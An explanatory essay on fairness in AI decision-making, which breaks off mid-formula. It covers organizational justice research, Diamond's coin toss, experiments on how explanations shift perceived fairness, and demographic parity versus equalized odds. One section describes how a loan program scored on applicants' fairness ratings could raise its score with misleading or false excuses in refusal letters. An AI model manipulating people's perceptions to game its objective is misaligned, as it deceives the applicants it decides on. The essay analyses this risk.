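# Fairness metrics as substitutes for perceived fairness in AI decisions

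## Perceived fairness, fairness metrics and the idea of replacing one with the other

Fairness in automated decisions has two common meanings. It can describe how a system distributes loans, jobs or other goods among the people who want them, or what those people think of how the system treated them. Suppose a bank's scoring program rejects a woman's loan application. An auditor could ask whether the bank distributed its loans fairly among the applicants, while a researcher could use a questionnaire to ask whether she feels fairly treated. The answers can differ. She may accept a refusal from a bank that rejects people like her far too often, or resent one that any sensible lender would have given her.

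The difference matters when a designer who wants fair decisions writes the program's objective, the quantity that the program maximizes, because the objective has to be measurable. The designer could use the applicants' reported sense of fairness or an allocation metric. An allocation metric is a number or condition that anyone can compute from the distribution of decisions or goods, such as whether two groups of applicants receive loans at the same rate. The proposal to use the metric instead is based on a worry about what a program may do to people's feelings once its score depends on them.

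### The parts of perceived fairness

Perceived fairness is a person's judgment that a decision, or the process behind it, was fair. It is a mental state, so others can only infer it from ratings or behaviour. Much of the research on it comes from organizational psychology, where the first studies of employees' sense of fairness date from the 1960s. Fortin points out in *Perspectives on Organisational Justice* that the field uses "justice" and "fairness" interchangeably.

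Judging a decision fair is different from liking it. The loan applicant can be unhappy about the refusal and still call it fair. Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice*, cites hundreds of studies in which perceived fairness was distinct from satisfaction with the outcome and predicted attitudes such as trust in management and commitment to the employer beyond what that satisfaction predicted.

Psychologists first studied distributive fairness, the fairness of who gets what. Adams argued in 1965 that people compare the ratio of what they receive to what they put in with somebody else's ratio, and feel a sense of equity when the two match. The applicant might compare themselves with a colleague on the same salary who got the loan. Later researchers added other rules that people accept in some settings, chiefly equal shares for all and shares according to need.

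Procedural fairness is the fairness of the way a decision is reached. Thibaut and Walker, who studied courtroom disputes in the 1970s, separated the fairness of the verdict from the fairness of the process, and they gave particular weight to the chance to state one's case. Leventhal widened the idea in 1980, arguing that people tend to find a procedure fair when it is consistent across people and over time, is unbiased and accurate, allows mistakes to be corrected, fits prevailing moral views, and takes into account the opinions of everyone it affects. A bank that refused the applicant because of an outdated address and gave her no way to correct it would fail on accuracy and correction, even if she was a poor credit risk.

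In 1986, Bies and Moag drew on a study of job recruitment to add interactional fairness, the fairness of how people are treated and informed. People judge their contact with whoever talks or writes to them during a procedure, as well as the procedure itself. Greenberg later divided interactional fairness into an interpersonal side, which covers courtesy and respect, and an informational side, which covers honest and adequate reasons. The applicant experiences both largely through the refusal letter.

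Researchers argued for years over how many parts perceived fairness has. In 2001, Colquitt tested a questionnaire and found that a model with four parts (distributive, procedural, interpersonal and informational) fitted the answers better than models with one, two or three. In studies that use his scales, ratings of distributive and procedural fairness still typically correlate in the .50s, and procedural and informational ratings in the .60s. A single overall score for perceived fairness therefore mixes several judgments, and a rise in the score could come from a change in any of them.

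### Perception against an outside standard

In organizational psychology, Fortin explains, an act is just because someone perceives it to be just, whereas in philosophy an act is just when it complies with some normative system, whatever anyone thinks of it. The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness takes the philosophical approach. When all claims to a good are equally strong, the theory consists of one principle, which *Treating Broome Fairly* gives as "Treat equal claims equally". The principle is relational, meaning that nobody can tell whether one person was treated fairly by looking at her case alone. A loan applicant usually sees only her own case, so her sense of fairness has to rest on evidence that could not show whether she was treated fairly by Broome's standard.

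Computer scientists, like philosophers, mostly treat fairness as separate from people's perceptions of it. Demographic parity and equalized odds, for example, are conditions on how decisions are distributed across groups. An analyst can use a bank's records to check whether its decisions meet these conditions, without asking applicants how they feel.

Other researchers want designers to consider how fair people find AI systems. In *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making*, Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2022) started from the position that a human-centred approach requires this. They reviewed 58 empirical studies and found that the studies defined and measured perceived fairness in very different ways and drew their samples almost entirely from Western democracies. A bank that wanted to score its program on perceived fairness would have no agreed scale to use.

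Colquitt remarks that the four-part division lets researchers offer managers four strategies for improving perceptions of fairness in their organizations. If justice is defined as perceived fairness, any strategy that improves the perception also improves justice. If there is an outside standard, perceptions can be wrong, so researchers would also have to check whether the strategy made the organization more just.

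### Diamond's coin toss

Decision theory offers one reason for a designer to include more than the allocation itself in the objective. In expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, a decision maker gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and values an option by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society both rank options this way, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi and many of his readers took the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism.

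Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, replied with an example that Epstein and Segal (1992) restate in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. In their version, a government has one indivisible unit of a good that two identical people, A and B, both want. The government can give the good to A or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

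| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | A gets the good | B gets the good |
| Give it to A | A gets the good | A gets the good |

Many people think tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets something is strictly better than simply choosing one, because the toss gives both a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, give the example of a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The result is equally good whichever patient gets the kidney, but it seems better if the one who goes without had a real chance of getting it.

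Expected utility over plain outcomes leaves no room for that preference. Write u(A) for the utility of A getting the good and u(B) for the utility of B getting it:

- value of the toss = ½u(A) + ½u(B), which is never more than the larger of u(A) and u(B);
- with equal claims u(A) = u(B) = u, so the value of the toss is exactly u, the same as giving the good to either.

The assumption responsible is the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. If the two outcomes here are equally good, replacing one with the other in half of the cases therefore cannot change the value of the whole. Bradley and Stefánsson describe the conflict using a related condition, State Dominance, under which an option that does at least as well as another in every state of the world must be at least as good overall.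 The toss and the gift do equally well under heads and under tails, so State Dominance implies that they are equally good. Broome's *Lessons from economics* presents the example as a direct counterexample to one of Harsanyi's three premises, that overall betterness obeys expected utility theory. Harsanyi kept the premise, arguing in 1975 that a taste for artificial randomization would lead to highly counterintuitive policies.

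A common answer keeps the formula but changes the description of the outcomes. If the toss is better because it is fair, then "A gets the good" leaves out something that matters. We can add the attribute "received fair treatment" to both possible results of the toss and give it some positive value f. The toss then has the value ½(u + f) + ½(u + f) = u + f, while the outright gift still has the value u. The new description also removes the government's reason to keep tossing forever. Under the original description, a government that preferred tossing to giving would face the same choice once the coin had landed, and would have the same reason to toss again. Under the new one, a second toss adds nothing because the winner already holds the good after a fair toss.

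Theorists disagree about how freely one may redescribe outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that in Leonard Savage's classic theory outcomes have to be specific in every way that matters for their evaluation, which favours redescription. But Savage's theory also treats every pairing of states with outcomes as an option. Once "B gets the good by a fair toss" is an outcome, the theory has to rank an option that delivers it in every state, including states where no coin comes down for B. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, responds to a different complaint, that unlimited redescription makes the theory empty because any behaviour then fits it. He accepts that any behaviour fits but denies that this is a defect. He argues that people care about politeness, predictability and feelings of regret as well as material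 goods, and that an outcome should include whatever the agent cares about. On this view a designer may add an attribute for fairness, but the view doesn't help in choosing which one, since it would admit any.

### A feeling or a fact

"Received fair treatment" can be read in two ways, and either fits the formula. On the felt reading, A and B feel that the government treated them fairly, and f is the value of that feeling. On the objective reading, f is the value of a fact about the procedure, such as each person's actual chance of one half.

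Perceived fairness and objective fairness can differ even in a coin toss. If the official uses a two-headed coin and neither A nor B ever finds out, the toss seems fair to both, although B never had a chance. If the coin is honest but B is convinced that it was not, B feels cheated despite having had an even chance.

Harsanyi's framework can lead a designer to treat fairness as a feeling. Social value in the framework is a sum of individual utilities, so fairness can only count through its effect on someone's utility. Bradley and Stefánsson describe the redescription strategy this way, with the harm of unfair treatment counted in the individual's wellbeing. A designer who thinks of wellbeing as how people feel will then include that harm in the objective as a grievance.

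The last step is optional. Broome complains that economists use "utility" both for a person's wellbeing and for a number that merely represents her preferences. In the second sense, B's utility can depend on whether the coin was honest even if B never learns the truth, because B can prefer a real chance to a fake one. Several theories are based on actual chances and do not depend on feelings. Bradley and Stefánsson favour a theory of chance-sensitive utility, in which individuals and planners can value chances, among other things, for their own sake. Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, had earlier extended decision theory to counterfactual prospects, so that what could have happened to the loser can count.

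Epstein and Segal instead give up independence at the level of society and prove that, under their weaker axioms, social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One simple example is the sum of the two expected utilities plus their product. If getting the good is worth 1 and going without is worth 0, giving it to A scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The fair toss gives each person an expected utility of ½ and scores ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.25. A toss weighted one third to two thirds scores about 1.22, so the even toss scores highest. The extra quarter point depends only on the probabilities, so it would disappear with the two-headed coin whatever A and B believed.

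### Scoring the allocation instead

Suppose the bank nevertheless chooses perceived fairness and rewards its program when applicants report that they feel fairly treated. The program can then raise its score by making different decisions. If it also writes the refusal letters, it can raise its score by changing how applicants feel about the same decisions. Research on human organizations suggests that this second method works. Fortin reports a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's reactions most when they came after an unfavourable outcome and when they were excuses rather than justifications. A refusal letter could offer such an excuse, and if a false excuse earns the same rating as a true one, the score gives the program no reason to prefer the true one. The evidence concerns employees and their managers, so it is better support for the claim that explanations can change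 how applicants feel than for any estimate of how much they would do so in lending. Whether a given program has an incentive to influence applicants in this way depends on the causal links between its actions and its score, for which there is a formal theory.

The proposed remedy is to score the allocation and use that score as a surrogate, a measurable quantity that replaces something not directly observable in an objective. A questionnaire rating is already a surrogate for the feeling behind it, but a letter that changes the feeling can also change the rating. The letter's wording doesn't affect the share of loans going to each group. Besides demographic parity and equalized odds, the candidate metrics include envy-freeness, under which no one prefers another person's share to their own. Diamond's case bears on the choice among them. A metric based only on who ended up with the good gives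 the toss and the outright gift to A the same score, because one person has the good either way. Distinguishing the two requires data on each person's chances, which has to come from a record of the procedure.

The main objection is that people care about how they are treated as well as what they receive. Fortin lists several motives that researchers have proposed. Fair treatment helps people predict and control what they will get, it signals their standing in a group, and some people value it on moral grounds even when the person treated unfairly is a stranger. Colquitt describes a 1989 survey by Folger and Konovsky that asked manufacturing plant employees about their latest salary increases. Ratings of the procedure predicted trust in the supervisor and commitment to the organization better than ratings of the outcome did, but ratings of the outcome better predicted satisfaction with pay.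 Loan applicants may care about treatment too, but a program scored only on the allocation could fully satisfy its metric while giving a refused applicant no hearing and no honest reason. A defender of the metric can reply that the bank could require hearings and honest reasons through rules separate from the program's objective. The bank would then need to check whether the program follows those rules, and asking applicants how they feel would bring back the ratings that the metric was supposed to replace.

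## How explanation and framing change perceived fairness while the decision stays the same

A rejected loan applicant usually knows little about the decision beyond what the bank tells her. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) describes employees in a similar position. They often have little direct knowledge of how their organization makes decisions, so they may judge fairness mainly, or only, by a manager's explanation. A different explanation could then lead them to judge the same decision differently.

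In the 1980s, psychologists began testing whether an explanation changes how fair a decision seems. In a 1987 study by Bies and Shapiro, MBA students read about a manager's questionable conduct. Half also read an excuse, which admits that something bad happened but denies responsibility for it. That half rated the manager as fairer, although the conduct was identical. Justifications, which accept responsibility but play down the harm, tend to improve people's reactions less than excuses do. Many workplace studies only asked employees whether they had received an adequate explanation. An employee who already thinks her boss is fair may be quicker to call his explanation adequate, so the experiments are better evidence that explanations change perceived fairness.

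Experiments with AI can hold the decision fixed more strictly, because researchers can show everyone the same output and vary only the presentation. They can add detail, cite an authority, select among true facts, choose a flattering comparison or give the system a human face. These are all examples of framing, which is the choice of wording, comparison or detail used to present an unchanged decision.

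### Irrelevant detail and appeals to authority

For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately discriminatory model and varied how much they told people about it. "Trust junk" means visualizations that encourage trust in a model without helping viewers assess it.

The model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which is required to practise law in the United States. The researchers had records of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, with grades and class ranks, but the model used only race and gender. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, this rule was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the discrimination made the model less accurate.

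After the researchers removed people who failed an attention check, 83 participants remained. Each saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions, each of which included everything from the one before it.

| | Baseline | Model | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 28 |
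| Information | Who built the model, the candidate's profile, the prediction | Adds accuracy statistics | Adds charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates |
| Trust in the model (scale total) | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Agreement that the model is fair across race (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The added information was correct, but it did not help participants judge whether the model was fair. Participants with the fullest explanation still agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two conditions combined. They also followed its mistakes more often (89.3% compared with 75.3%).

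The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker than the evidence on trust and agreement. The sample was small, and answers to three of the four fairness questions (on gender bias, bias in general and ethics) did not differ significantly between conditions. Answers to the question about race did (p = 0.035), but the researchers report only an overall test, which doesn't establish which conditions differed. If the four questions were independent and presentation had no effect, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one of them reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The results for agreement (p = 0.0025) and trust (p = 0.012) are harder to attribute to chance.

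The written comments are consistent with the race ratings. Twelve of the 28 Baseline participants mentioned problems with race or gender in the predictions, more than in either of the other conditions. Nobody in any condition worked out the rule, and only three people came close to identifying part of it. One law student objected that grades and school rankings are imperfect predictors, but the model did not use them.

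The researchers had tried to encourage that mistake. People who can't see how a system works tend to make up their own explanation, which Correll and colleagues call a folk algorithm. A profile that lists grades, test scores and family income suggests that the model uses them. The charts in the fullest condition strengthened this impression by showing where the candidate stood on each feature. If a candidate had low grades and the model predicted failure, a participant could easily conclude that the grades led to the prediction.

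The explanations also appealed to authority by saying that the model came from a prestigious university and by calling a simple rule an "AI system". Correll and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's views of a system's complexity and competence depended on whether it was called "artificial intelligence" or a "statistical model". However, the university's name appeared in all three conditions, so their experiment can't show how much it mattered. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the amount of information from the effect of particular items. The race rating was already 4.8 when participants had only the accuracy statistics, and the charts did not raise it further, but agreement was highest with the charts.

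### Selective facts and favourable comparisons

An accuracy of 93.7% sounds impressive to someone who hasn't been told that predicting a pass for everyone would be 94.8% accurate. The profiles of similar candidates also left out a comparison, because they showed the candidates' actual exam results but not what the model would have predicted for them. One profile therefore showed that a Black man had passed, but not that the model would have predicted he'd fail.

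Managers use comparisons in a similar way. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe the "referential account", a justification that gives people a more favourable standard for judging an outcome. A bank could tell the applicant that it rejected most people with her income that month, which might make her own rejection seem less like a slight. People also make their own comparisons. In experiments by Folger and colleagues in the 1980s, participants felt angry and resentful about a bad result when they could easily imagine a better one under a different procedure, and a credible explanation reduced those feelings. This is evidence that explanations can weaken an unfavourable comparison, but it doesn't show how much a favourable comparison would help by itself.

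Selective explanation is especially easy with counterfactual explanations, which tell someone what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise, because a single decision usually has many correct ones. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the fictional case of Alice, whose loan application Bob rejects using a model based on income, gender and years worked. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. Bob could also have told her that she would have got the loan if she had been a man. He says he prefers explanations that change as few features as possible, so he should have given her this one, which changes only her gender.

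The formal definition of cherry-picking generalizes Bob's breach of his own rule. A utility function u(x, e) scores every explanation e that a provider's models and methods can generate for a case x, for example by giving higher scores to explanations that change fewer features. The explanations are then ranked by score, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if its rank is greater than 1, meaning that a different one ranked higher by the provider's own criterion.

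The definition depends on knowing the criterion that the provider really used. Hinns and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. Two of the possible explanations are:

- she would have got the loan as a man earning €28,000, which changes two features;
- she would have got it as a woman of 31 earning €26,000 in a permanent job, which changes three.

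The explanation that mentions gender ranks better if the provider counts changes. If the provider instead puts the features on a common scale and measures the distance from the original application, the explanation without gender ranks better, with a distance of about 1.02 compared with 1.04. Both measures are standard, so a provider who chooses between them after seeing the candidates can defend either explanation, and an auditor who checks the calculation will find nothing wrong with it. Hinns and colleagues conclude that detection is very limited in practice, even for auditors with full access to the procedure, and recommend reproducible and standardized procedures instead of relying on detection afterwards.

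Their work is about what auditors can detect, and they did not measure anyone's sense of fairness. The claim that selective explanations make people feel more fairly treated therefore rests on experiments like the bar exam study, in which selection was only one factor. Still, Alice would probably have felt differently about the bank if the explanation had mentioned her gender.

Researchers use the term fairwashing for explanations that make a model appear fairer than it is. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that explanations generated after the fact can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They argue that observed data alone cannot show whether an explanation depends on a protected attribute such as race, because answering that causal question requires causal assumptions. If they are right, even an honest after-the-fact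 explanation is weak evidence of fairness.

### Human-like presentation

Participants in the bar exam study judged decisions about other people, whereas Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, studied how people react to a decision about themselves. They invited 801 people on Prolific, a paid survey website, to apply to join a pool of participants for well-paid market research. The company offering the work was fictitious, but the applicants believed it was real, and many people on such sites depend on the income.

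The applicants wrote a short pitch for themselves and then learned whether they had been successful. Nobody evaluated their answers, and the researchers assigned acceptance and rejection at random. There were eight groups of about 100 people, half of them accepted and half rejected. Some applicants believed that an HR employee had assessed them, and others that a plain algorithm had. A third set also believed that an algorithm had assessed them, but read a short explanation that it considered their demographic details and mindset and compared them with earlier successful applicants. The rest dealt with an algorithm called "Emily", which had a photograph of a real woman and chatted with greetings, emojis and typing errors.

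Afterwards the applicants rated all four parts of perceived fairness on versions of Colquitt's scales. The explanation of the algorithm raised ratings of informational fairness but had no significant effect on ratings of procedural or distributive fairness. Emily raised ratings of interpersonal and informational fairness. She may also have lowered ratings of procedural fairness, but this result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

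Accepted applicants rated the procedure as fairer than rejected ones did, although both groups had gone through the same random draw. Applicants also gave higher ratings for how well they had been informed after reading that an algorithm had compared them with earlier applicants, even though no such comparison had taken place. The researchers told them the truth only at the end of the survey.

The lack of effect on procedural fairness also limits what one can claim for explanations. Ochmann and colleagues used a brief, general message, and some applicants may have disliked learning that the algorithm would consider their demographic details. A longer or more flattering explanation might have done better, but other studies have also had mixed results. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Lee and colleagues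 in which explaining a system's general decision process did not increase perceived fairness, and another by Binns and colleagues that compared four styles of explanation and found that none was clearly best.

### When explanations expose unfairness

An explanation can also lower perceived fairness by revealing real bias. If the bank tells an applicant that her gender counted against her, she will probably conclude, correctly, that the bank treated her unfairly. Goyal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice this kind of bias, and whether people who notice it then make fairer decisions.

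The researchers recruited 369 people and kept 350 after attention checks. Participants saw a model's prediction for each small-loan applicant and judged whether the applicant would repay on time. The loan records came from the lending website Prosper and did not include gender, so the researchers assigned genders so that 60% of men and 40% of women repaid on time. A model trained on these records learned to favour men.

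In one version of the study, the model used each applicant's gender, a protected feature, and participants could see it. In the other, the applicant's college replaced gender. Some were women's colleges, so college was a proxy that carried information about gender without naming it. Each participant saw two sets of ten applicants. In each set, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

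Adding the chart had the following effects in the first set of ten:

| | Model sees gender | Model sees college |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model as fair across genders | Down 0.89 points | Up 0.11 points (not significant) |
| Share of women whom participants accepted | Down 13 percentage points | Down 7 percentage points |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | Down 0.13 | Down 0.10 |

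When the chart showed gender as a factor, participants rightly rated the model as much less fair. They didn't notice the same bias when the model discriminated through the applicant's college. In both versions, the chart made participants' own decisions less equal. Some who saw the chart justified rejecting graduates of women's colleges by writing that the applicant had not gone to a good college. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalize the model's predictions instead of challenging them.

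Between the two sets, the researchers told everyone that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that US anti-discrimination guidance uses as a warning sign. Some people in the college version also learned which colleges were associated with women. In this group, people with the charts then lowered their fairness rating of the model by 0.66 points. The share of women they accepted rose by 10 percentage points, and the ratio of acceptance rates rose by 0.16. Without the charts, the same information lowered the fairness rating by 0.42 points but did not significantly change the decisions.

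Much of the improvement from combining explanation with disclosure was a recovery from the harm that the charts had done. When Goyal and colleagues compared people who had both the charts and the full disclosure with people who had neither, the ratio of acceptance rates was only 0.03 higher in the first group, and the difference was not significant. Every participant received some disclosure before the second set, so practice or a growing suspicion about the study's purpose could also explain part of the change.

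Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 Americans, equally divided between Black and white and between men and women, to decide whether to grant parole in cases drawn from Florida criminal records. They had altered the records so that race and sex were no longer related to criminal history or reoffending.

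Each participant made parole decisions in three conditions, in varying order: alone, with a recommendation from an AI system, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the system's racial bias. The absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates averaged 26.6 percentage points when they decided alone, 16.7 with the recommendation and 11.1 with the chart as well. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Among candidates who were refused parole, the share who had reoffended rose from 45.3% when participants decided alone to 53.5% with the recommendation and 62.8% with the chart as well.

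The racial gap may have fallen largely because participants made more decisions at each stage, with 8 alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. With only four Black and four white candidates, one mistake changes the accuracy for a group by 25 points, so even an unbiased person will often show a large gap. If everyone had a 60% chance of getting each case right, regardless of race, the average gap would be about 27 points with 8 decisions, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32, which is close to what Daish and colleagues report. They say that a simulation they ran before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but this calculation suggests that the effect could account for most of the improvement.

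The study also used no real AI system. The recommendations were equally likely to be right or wrong, and the bias charts displayed random numbers. If the charts did make people fairer, it wasn't by giving them accurate information about a model. The charts may have reminded people to be careful about race. Daish and colleagues think that varying the order of the conditions helps to rule this out, but it would only spread any lasting effect of the reminder across the other conditions, and the third condition would still include the charts.

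Other studies suggest that the type of explanation affects perceived fairness. Goyal and colleagues report that, in work by Dodge and colleagues, showing people the outcomes of similar cases helped them notice unfair differences between the cases. Describing how each feature influenced a decision increased people's confidence and their ratings of fairness. Participants in the bar exam study also saw similar cases, but with the real exam results instead of the model's predictions.

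### Looking fair and being fair

Greenberg, who split interactional fairness in two, also distinguished between looking fair and being fair. In a 1990 review, he applied research on impression management, or how people try to control the way others see them, to fairness at work. Managers and companies have reasons to care about looking fair whether or not they are. In the hiring experiment, all four kinds of fairness rating predicted applicants' attitudes towards the company, equally well for human and algorithmic decision makers.

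Trying to look fair isn't wrong in itself. A bank that treats applicants fairly can still look unfair to them, perhaps because they distrust algorithms, and a truthful account of its procedure could correct the mistake. The bank would then be changing perceptions without changing its decisions, just as Bob did with Alice. It is hard to say what separates the bank's case from Bob's.

An explanation can mislead even if everything in it is true. Bob told Alice nothing false, and his explanation even helped her get a loan, but it misled her about why he had turned her down. The bar exam explanations were also accurate. Looking for an intent to deceive won't catch every misleading explanation either. Bob meant to hide something, but Correll and colleagues warn that designers can mislead people without meaning to. If a program writes the refusal letters and learns from applicants' ratings which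 ones work best, there may be no intent behind what the letters say.

A better test is whether an explanation helps people tell fair decisions from unfair ones. Suppose that researchers ask people to rate a fair model and an unfair one, both with and without the explanation. They could then calculate:

- gap with the explanation = rating of the fair model − rating of the unfair model;
- gap without it = the same difference among people who did not see the explanation.

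An explanation informs people if it widens the gap between their ratings of a fair model and a biased one, but if it raises both ratings by the same amount, it has only made people more favourable. The chart in the loan study seems to have informed people when it displayed gender, since it lowered the rating of a biased model. The extra detail in the bar exam study did not lower any rating of an even more biased model. Neither study included a fair model, so neither could measure the full gap.

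This test requires agreement about which model is fair, and people who accept different standards may disagree. An alternative for a single applicant is to ask whether she would change her judgment if she knew what the bank had left out. Alice presumably would, and so would someone given a sham voice, a chance to speak that could not affect the decision. Applicants can't apply this second test themselves because they don't know what is missing, and a bank that has left something out has little reason to apply it for them.

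In the bar exam study, the missing fact was that the model's pass rate was zero for Black men and 100% for everyone else. Anyone with a full list of the model's predictions could have worked this out, regardless of how many charts came with the list.

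## Demographic parity and equalized odds

Demographic parity and equalized odds both compare a system's decisions across groups of people. To check them, an auditor needs the system's decisions, each person's group and, for equalized odds, the outcome the system was meant to predict. The bar exam model fails both conditions as badly as a model can, but a system can also satisfy one and fail the other.

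### Definitions

Suppose a bank decides on loan applications from two groups, A and B. Three variables describe each applicant:

- D is the decision, 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal;
- G is the applicant's group, A or B;
- Y is the true outcome, 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not.

Demographic parity means that both groups get loans at the same rate. In symbols, where P stands for a share and the vertical bar means "among people with":

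P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds as an alternative. It compares only people who have the same true outcome:

- P(D = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = B, Y = 1);
- P(D = 1 | G = A, Y = 0) = P(D = 1 | G = B, Y = 0).

The top line compares true positive rates (TPR), the share of qualified applicants (those who would repay) who get a loan. The bottom line compares false positive rates (FPR), the share of unqualified applicants who get one. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

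Demographic parity does not depend on the outcome Y, so a bank can check it as soon as it makes its decisions. Equalized odds is harder to check, since the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Credit bureaus can supply some of the missing information with records of how people repaid other lenders. Hardt and colleagues warn that the recorded outcome may be unreliable or biased. Arrest records, for example, depend on whom the police choose to arrest as well as on who commits crimes.

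### A worked example

Suppose 100 people apply from each group. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 40 would, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. The bank can't tell exactly who would repay. The table compares three sets of decisions the bank might make, each named after a condition it satisfies. Predictive parity, the last of them, means that borrowers from both groups are equally likely to repay.

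| | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans in group A | 56 (48 qualified, 8 unqualified) | 50 (45 qualified, 5 unqualified) | 60 (48 qualified, 12 unqualified) |
| Loans in group B | 44 (32 qualified, 12 unqualified) | 50 (35 qualified, 15 unqualified) | 40 (32 qualified, 8 unqualified) |
| True positive rate | A 80%, B 80% | A 75%, B 87.5% | A 80%, B 80% |
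| False positive rate | A 20%, B 20% | A 12.5%, B 25% | A 30%, B 13.3% |
| Share of borrowers who would repay | A 85.7%, B 72.7% | A 90%, B 70% | A 80%, B 80% |

The bank satisfies equalized odds by accepting 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups. Group B is still approved less often, because a smaller share of its members is qualified. Its approval rate is 79% of group A's, just below the 80% warning level in US guidance.

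To satisfy demographic parity, the bank makes 50 loans in each group. A qualified applicant then has a 75% chance of a loan in group A and an 87.5% chance in group B. An unqualified applicant from group B is twice as likely to get a loan as one from group A. Under predictive parity, the loans are equally safe in both groups, but unqualified applicants from group A are more than twice as likely to get one as those from group B.

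### Why the conditions conflict

A group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who get loans, depends on how the bank treats its qualified and unqualified members and on how many of each there are. If b is the base rate, then:

selection rate = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)

For group A under equalized odds, this gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. When both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives:

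difference in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates)

In the example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, the difference between 56% and 44%. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, qualified applicants are no more likely to get a loan than unqualified ones, as in a lottery. So when the base rates differ, a bank that predicts repayment better than a lottery can't satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

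The same equation underlies one of Hardt and colleagues' main objections to demographic parity. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so it would lend to 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Its decisions would satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues also repeat a 2012 argument by Dwork and colleagues that demographic parity allows a bank to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it lends to the same percentage of each. A bank with little data on one group could do this unintentionally.

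The first objection is more convincing in some settings than in others. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to jobs and university places, where equal proportions may be a legal or institutional goal, but finds it hard to justify for predictions of crime. If past discrimination contributed to the difference in base rates, a bank with perfectly accurate predictions would still pass on the effects of that discrimination.

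Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give people a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups, which means that among people in either group with a score of 70%, for example, 70% have the outcome;
- balance for the positive class, which means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups;
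- balance for the negative class, which means the same for people who do not have the outcome.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. The reasoning is short. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would not, with both averages the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so:

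b × y + (1 − b) × x = b, which rearranges to (1 − b) × x = b × (1 − y)

With perfect prediction, x is 0 and y is 1, and the equation holds for any base rate. Any other pair of averages satisfies it at only one base rate. If x is 0.4 and y is 0.6, for instance, the base rate has to be 0.5 in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect, so relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't remove the conflict. The same conflict applies to human decision makers.

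Chouldechova studied the conflict through a public dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity because defendants with a high-risk label were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

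Both claims can be true. If PPV is the share of positive predictions that turn out to be right and FNR is the share of actual positives that the system misses, then in any group:

FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

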